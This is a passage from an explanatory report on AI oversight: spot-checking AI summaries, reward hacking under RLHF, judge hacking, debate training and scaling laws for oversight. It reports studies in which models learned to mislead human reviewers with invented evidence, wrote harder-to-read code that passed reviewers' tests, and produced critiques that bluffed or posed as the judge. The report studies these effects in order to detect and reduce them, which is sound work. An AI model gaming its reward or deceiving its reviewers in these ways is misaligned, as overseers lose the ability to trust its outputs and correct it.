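The officer therefore has only about a 27% chance of coming across any of the errors. Checking 25 clips would make the chance slightly better than even, and checking 76 clips, or 38 minutes of the recording, would raise it to 95%.

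These figures assume that the officer recognises every error. If the officer notices each error only 70% of the time, the chance of finding any by checking 12 clips falls to about 20%. Finding no errors in 12 clips is also weak evidence that the rest are correct. If 25 of the 120 descriptions were wrong, a random sample of 12 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

Targeted checks can do much better. The officer might pick out 20 clips where two AI systems give different descriptions, or where several people speak at once. If two of the three errors are in that group, checking 12 of the 20 at random gives about an 85% chance of meeting at least one:

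1 − (8/20) × (7/19) = 0.853

But if none of the errors are in the group, the chance is zero. The officer can guard against this by checking nine clips from the group and three from the other 100. The sample then has about a 72% chance of including an error if the group contains two of the errors, and about a 9% chance if it contains none.

Clips that matter most to the decision are worth checking even if they don't look suspicious. If the council will act on a vote at the end of the meeting, the officer should play the recording of that vote. The officer can estimate the AI's overall error rate only from the random checks, because the targeted clips are not typical of the recording.

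The AI should not choose all the clips. If it offers 12 clips as evidence for its summary and none of them shows an error in it, the officer could check every clip and still find none of the three mistakes. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, because an AI that missed an objection is unlikely to offer a clip of it. Even an accurate clip can mislead if it ends after a resident says "I support the plan" but before they add "as long as you keep the crossing".

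The medical experiments don't show how many errors people would catch in a summary of a long recording. To find out, an organisation could have several people watch some recordings in full and agree on what happened. It could then plant errors in the summaries, such as a wrong vote, a missing objection or a sarcastic remark taken literally, and give one group of reviewers timestamps, another a transcript and a third random clips. It should report which errors each group found and how long each group spent. Later outcomes can also help with some recordings. For example, people who attended a meeting may correct its minutes at the next one.

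### Telling synthetic media from real

Whether a recording is real is a different question from whether an AI's output is correct. An AI system can summarise a real meeting wrongly, and a synthetic voice can read out an accurate translation. People may also be poor at recognising AI-generated material. Participants in a study by Shekar and colleagues recognised who had written a medical answer only about half the time, although voices and video offer other clues. Any measured accuracy may go out of date as the systems that generate such material improve. Even fairly good judgment is of limited use when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, and a reviewer judges both kinds correctly 70% of the time. The reviewer will flag 7 synthetic recordings and 297 real ones, so only about 2% of the flagged recordings will be fake. When it matters whether a recording is real, finding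 out who made it and whether anyone has altered the file is usually safer than relying on how it looks or sounds.

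## Training a model on reviewers' verdicts

When developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the reviewers approved. If they approve a certain kind of error, they will see more of it. This differs from reading mammograms, where a radiologist's mistake doesn't make the next mammogram harder to read.

Suppose a model answers customers' questions either in a plain style that admits any doubts or in a polished style that leaves them out and adds supporting detail, some of it wrong. Reviewers judge 100 answers in each style.

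| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 70 |
| Right answers that reviewers approve | 72 | 63 |
| Wrong answers that reviewers approve | 6 | 21 |
| Total approved | 78 | 84 |
| Correct verdicts by the reviewers | 86 | 72 |

Before training, the model uses the polished style for one answer in ten. A test on all its answers at this stage would find the reviewers right about 85% of the time. Polished answers win more approval, so training makes them more common. If the model ends up using only that style, approval rises from 79% to 84% while the share of correct answers falls from 79% to 70%. The reviewers are then right only 72% of the time, although they are working exactly as before.

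In general, if a share *a* of the answers are right, and reviewers approve a share *r* of the right answers and *w* of the wrong ones, then:

approval = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

For the plain answers, the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The model could raise it to 84% by getting 90% of its answers right. It could also reach 84% without becoming more accurate, if its wrong answers became so convincing that reviewers approved 60% of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell these two cases apart. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

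### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could look at the story. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program written by another small model, and could run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an output came from before or after training.

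Collecting human verdicts during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts about similar answers, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, they gave a reward when the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot, the students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

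| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

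The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. The reviewers didn't put in less effort either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

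After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and reviewers found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, whereas developers use legibility training to make them easier to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's program from before this training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

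Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than training itself.

The models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. On the other hand, the researchers dropped people who did badly in a trial round and did not train the models on the remaining reviewers' verdicts. A model trained directly on those verdicts might have misled the reviewers more.

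The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. A detector that catches sabotage trained into a model deliberately may therefore miss misleading behaviour that a model picks up by accident.

### Judge hacking and juries

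Judge hacking means winning approval by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Occasional random mistakes do less damage because they don't consistently reward the same behaviour. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

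Suppose each of three reviewers normally approves 30% of wrong answers, and a certain style raises this to 70% for one of them. If all three judge independently and the majority decides, they approve 38% of wrong answers in that style, compared with 70% if the susceptible reviewer judges alone. But if the style works equally well on all three, the majority approves 78%, which is worse than relying on one reviewer.

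A jury therefore needs members who make different mistakes, and such members can be hard to find among AI models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found that voting helped people, but no kind of jury significantly improved AI judges' accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This pattern reversed when the judges were diverse, which gives some support to the argument for diversity.

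Neither study trained a model to win over the jury, so they don't show how well juries resist judge hacking. A model might still learn a style that convinces two of the three members. Developers could keep some reviewers out of training and compare their verdicts with the jury's. If the jury's approval rises but the outside reviewers' doesn't, the model may have learned what the jury likes.

### Whether debate produces better rewards

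An AI critic could warn reviewers about errors in a polished answer. But as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the reviewer recognises it as one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether critics make reward labels more accurate. In each debate, a strong model proposed an answer, and a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

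The judges were scored using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debater | AI judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
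| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, and judges did not reject many more right answers. The reduction matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

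In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Once judges had a critic's opinion to read, they did much less checking themselves and tended to trust the opinion instead of verifying it. The study had only five pairings, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. It also included no model training, so it shows that debate can improve the labels at the start of training, but not whether they stay accurate as training continues.

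### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training.

In the debate version, the model being trained alternated between writing a solution as the generator and writing a short critique of it as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it voted "correct" six times, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

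Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the AI judge alone. When the researchers rewarded correct final answers directly, it peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and this perfect reward.

The difference was larger later in training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is especially useful where no reference answers exist, because developers then can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

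In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers think that models will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. Limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from winning through length, but also left them less room to explain a subtle error.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Rebuttals may matter more when the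 judge is very weak or when the critic has learned to mislead.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to identify wrong solutions when it didn't have to persuade anyone. A critic that can identify the right answer may still fail to convince a judge that rarely changes its verdict.

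According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker AI judge. The model became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms and judge hacking got worse. The two groups used different models, problems and training methods. Kenton and colleagues also note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. It is unclear which of these differences explains the opposite results.

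All the judges in these training experiments were AI models, and every problem had a final answer that a program could check. The results make debate a promising source of reward for such problems, but they are weaker evidence about training on human verdicts or on tasks such as judging a research plan, where persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to expose.

### How the gap in ability affects oversight

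A reviewer who can oversee today's model may struggle with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. One game was debate, in which the judge was the overseer.

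The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role in each game, using the system that ranks chess players. If *O* is the overseer's rating and *M* is the rating of the model it oversees, then:

chance that oversight succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. The researchers compared these ratings with a measure of general ability. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed.

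Developers might also oversee a much stronger model in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point rating advantage over an equally capable model, and this advantage shrinks by one point for each point by which the other model is more capable. Overseeing a model 400 points more capable in one step then has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of success at each step, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail.

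Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success in debate, compared with 13.5% in Mafia, a game about spotting a hidden enemy. The chance was 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI escape. A debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with the rest.

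The general ability ratings came from Chatbot Arena, so they partly reflect which replies people like. The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The researchers also measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains from those measurements. No people played, so the 51.7% isn't an estimate of how often a human judge would succeed.

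### The cost of human judgments

People can supervise only as much of this training as their time allows. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly, which they call debate query complexity.

One of their procedures works as follows. The first debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the second points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step the second debater chose, then checks its two inputs and its output. If the calculation has *s* steps, the number of bits the judge has to read is at most:

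log₂(*s*) + 3

For a calculation of a million steps, this is about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. About 20 of the 23 bits identify the disputed step, which software could do, so a person would only need to check the remaining three.

This proof assumes that the debaters can find any error, that the judge never makes one, and that each step is exactly right or wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real AI models would be as efficient. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that its debate protocol is the best possible for each problem unless researchers assume more about human judgments. Further progress may require a better understanding of how people judge.

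A realistic estimate of the human time a debate needs has to allow for people's mistakes. Suppose a debate requires five human judgments of two minutes each, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If three people make each judgment independently and the majority decides, this rises to more than 99%, but the debate takes 30 minutes of human time instead of 10.

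Suppose developers need rewards for 100,000 answers. People could judge every debate, or an AI judge could supply the rewards while people check 500 debates at each of ten points during training.

| Plan | Human judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One person per judgment, all debates | 500,000 | 16,667 |
| Three people per judgment, all debates | 1,500,000 | 50,000 |
| AI judge, one person per judgment on the sample | 25,000 | 833 |
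| AI judge, three people per judgment on the sample | 75,000 | 2,500 |

The first plan would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Sampling would take far less work, but the AI judge would still supply every reward, so the model could learn to exploit the judge's errors. The sample would help developers notice when the AI judge and people start to disagree.

Asking more people does not correct mistakes that they all share. If the AI judge makes the same mistakes, the sample will not reveal them, so developers also need some questions with known answers.

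### Signs that a model is exploiting its reviewers

The clearest warning sign is approval that keeps rising while accuracy on hidden reference questions stays the same or falls. To check for this, developers can set aside questions with reference answers and never use them for rewards. At regular points in training, the model answers these questions, and the usual reviewers judge the answers along with their ordinary work. In the customer-service example, the reviewers would approve about 36% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, a much larger rise than in total approval.

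The model has to write new answers each time, because errors planted before training began would have the old style, and reviewers might catch them as well as before. With 100 wrong answers at each point, the margin of error on a change in the share approved is about 14 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an increase like the one from 41% to 65% in Wen and colleagues' study, but too large to detect an increase of five points.

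Some other changes are worth investigating:

- Reviewers with plenty of time, or specialists, increasingly reject answers that the usual reviewers approve.
- Outputs become longer, more emphatic or harder to read without becoming more accurate. They may also start to comment on the review itself. In the mathematics experiment without a critic, about 90% of solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, in text that posed as the judge or a critic.
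- Reviewers explain their verdicts more briefly. In the same experiment, the AI judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Human reviewers might also write less simply because they have had more practice.
- In debates, one side starts to win almost every time, although the accuracy of the answers has not changed.

Reading a few outputs is not a reliable substitute for these checks. Wen and colleagues warn that a model that misleads reviewers may also mislead its developers.

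If accuracy on the hidden items has fallen, developers can go back to an earlier version of the model and change the reward before continuing training. They should keep a second set of reference items for the final test, since a version chosen for its high score on the first set may have scored well partly by luck. For tasks without reference answers, they can use similar questions whose answers are known, but the model's errors may be harder to notice on questions that nobody can check.
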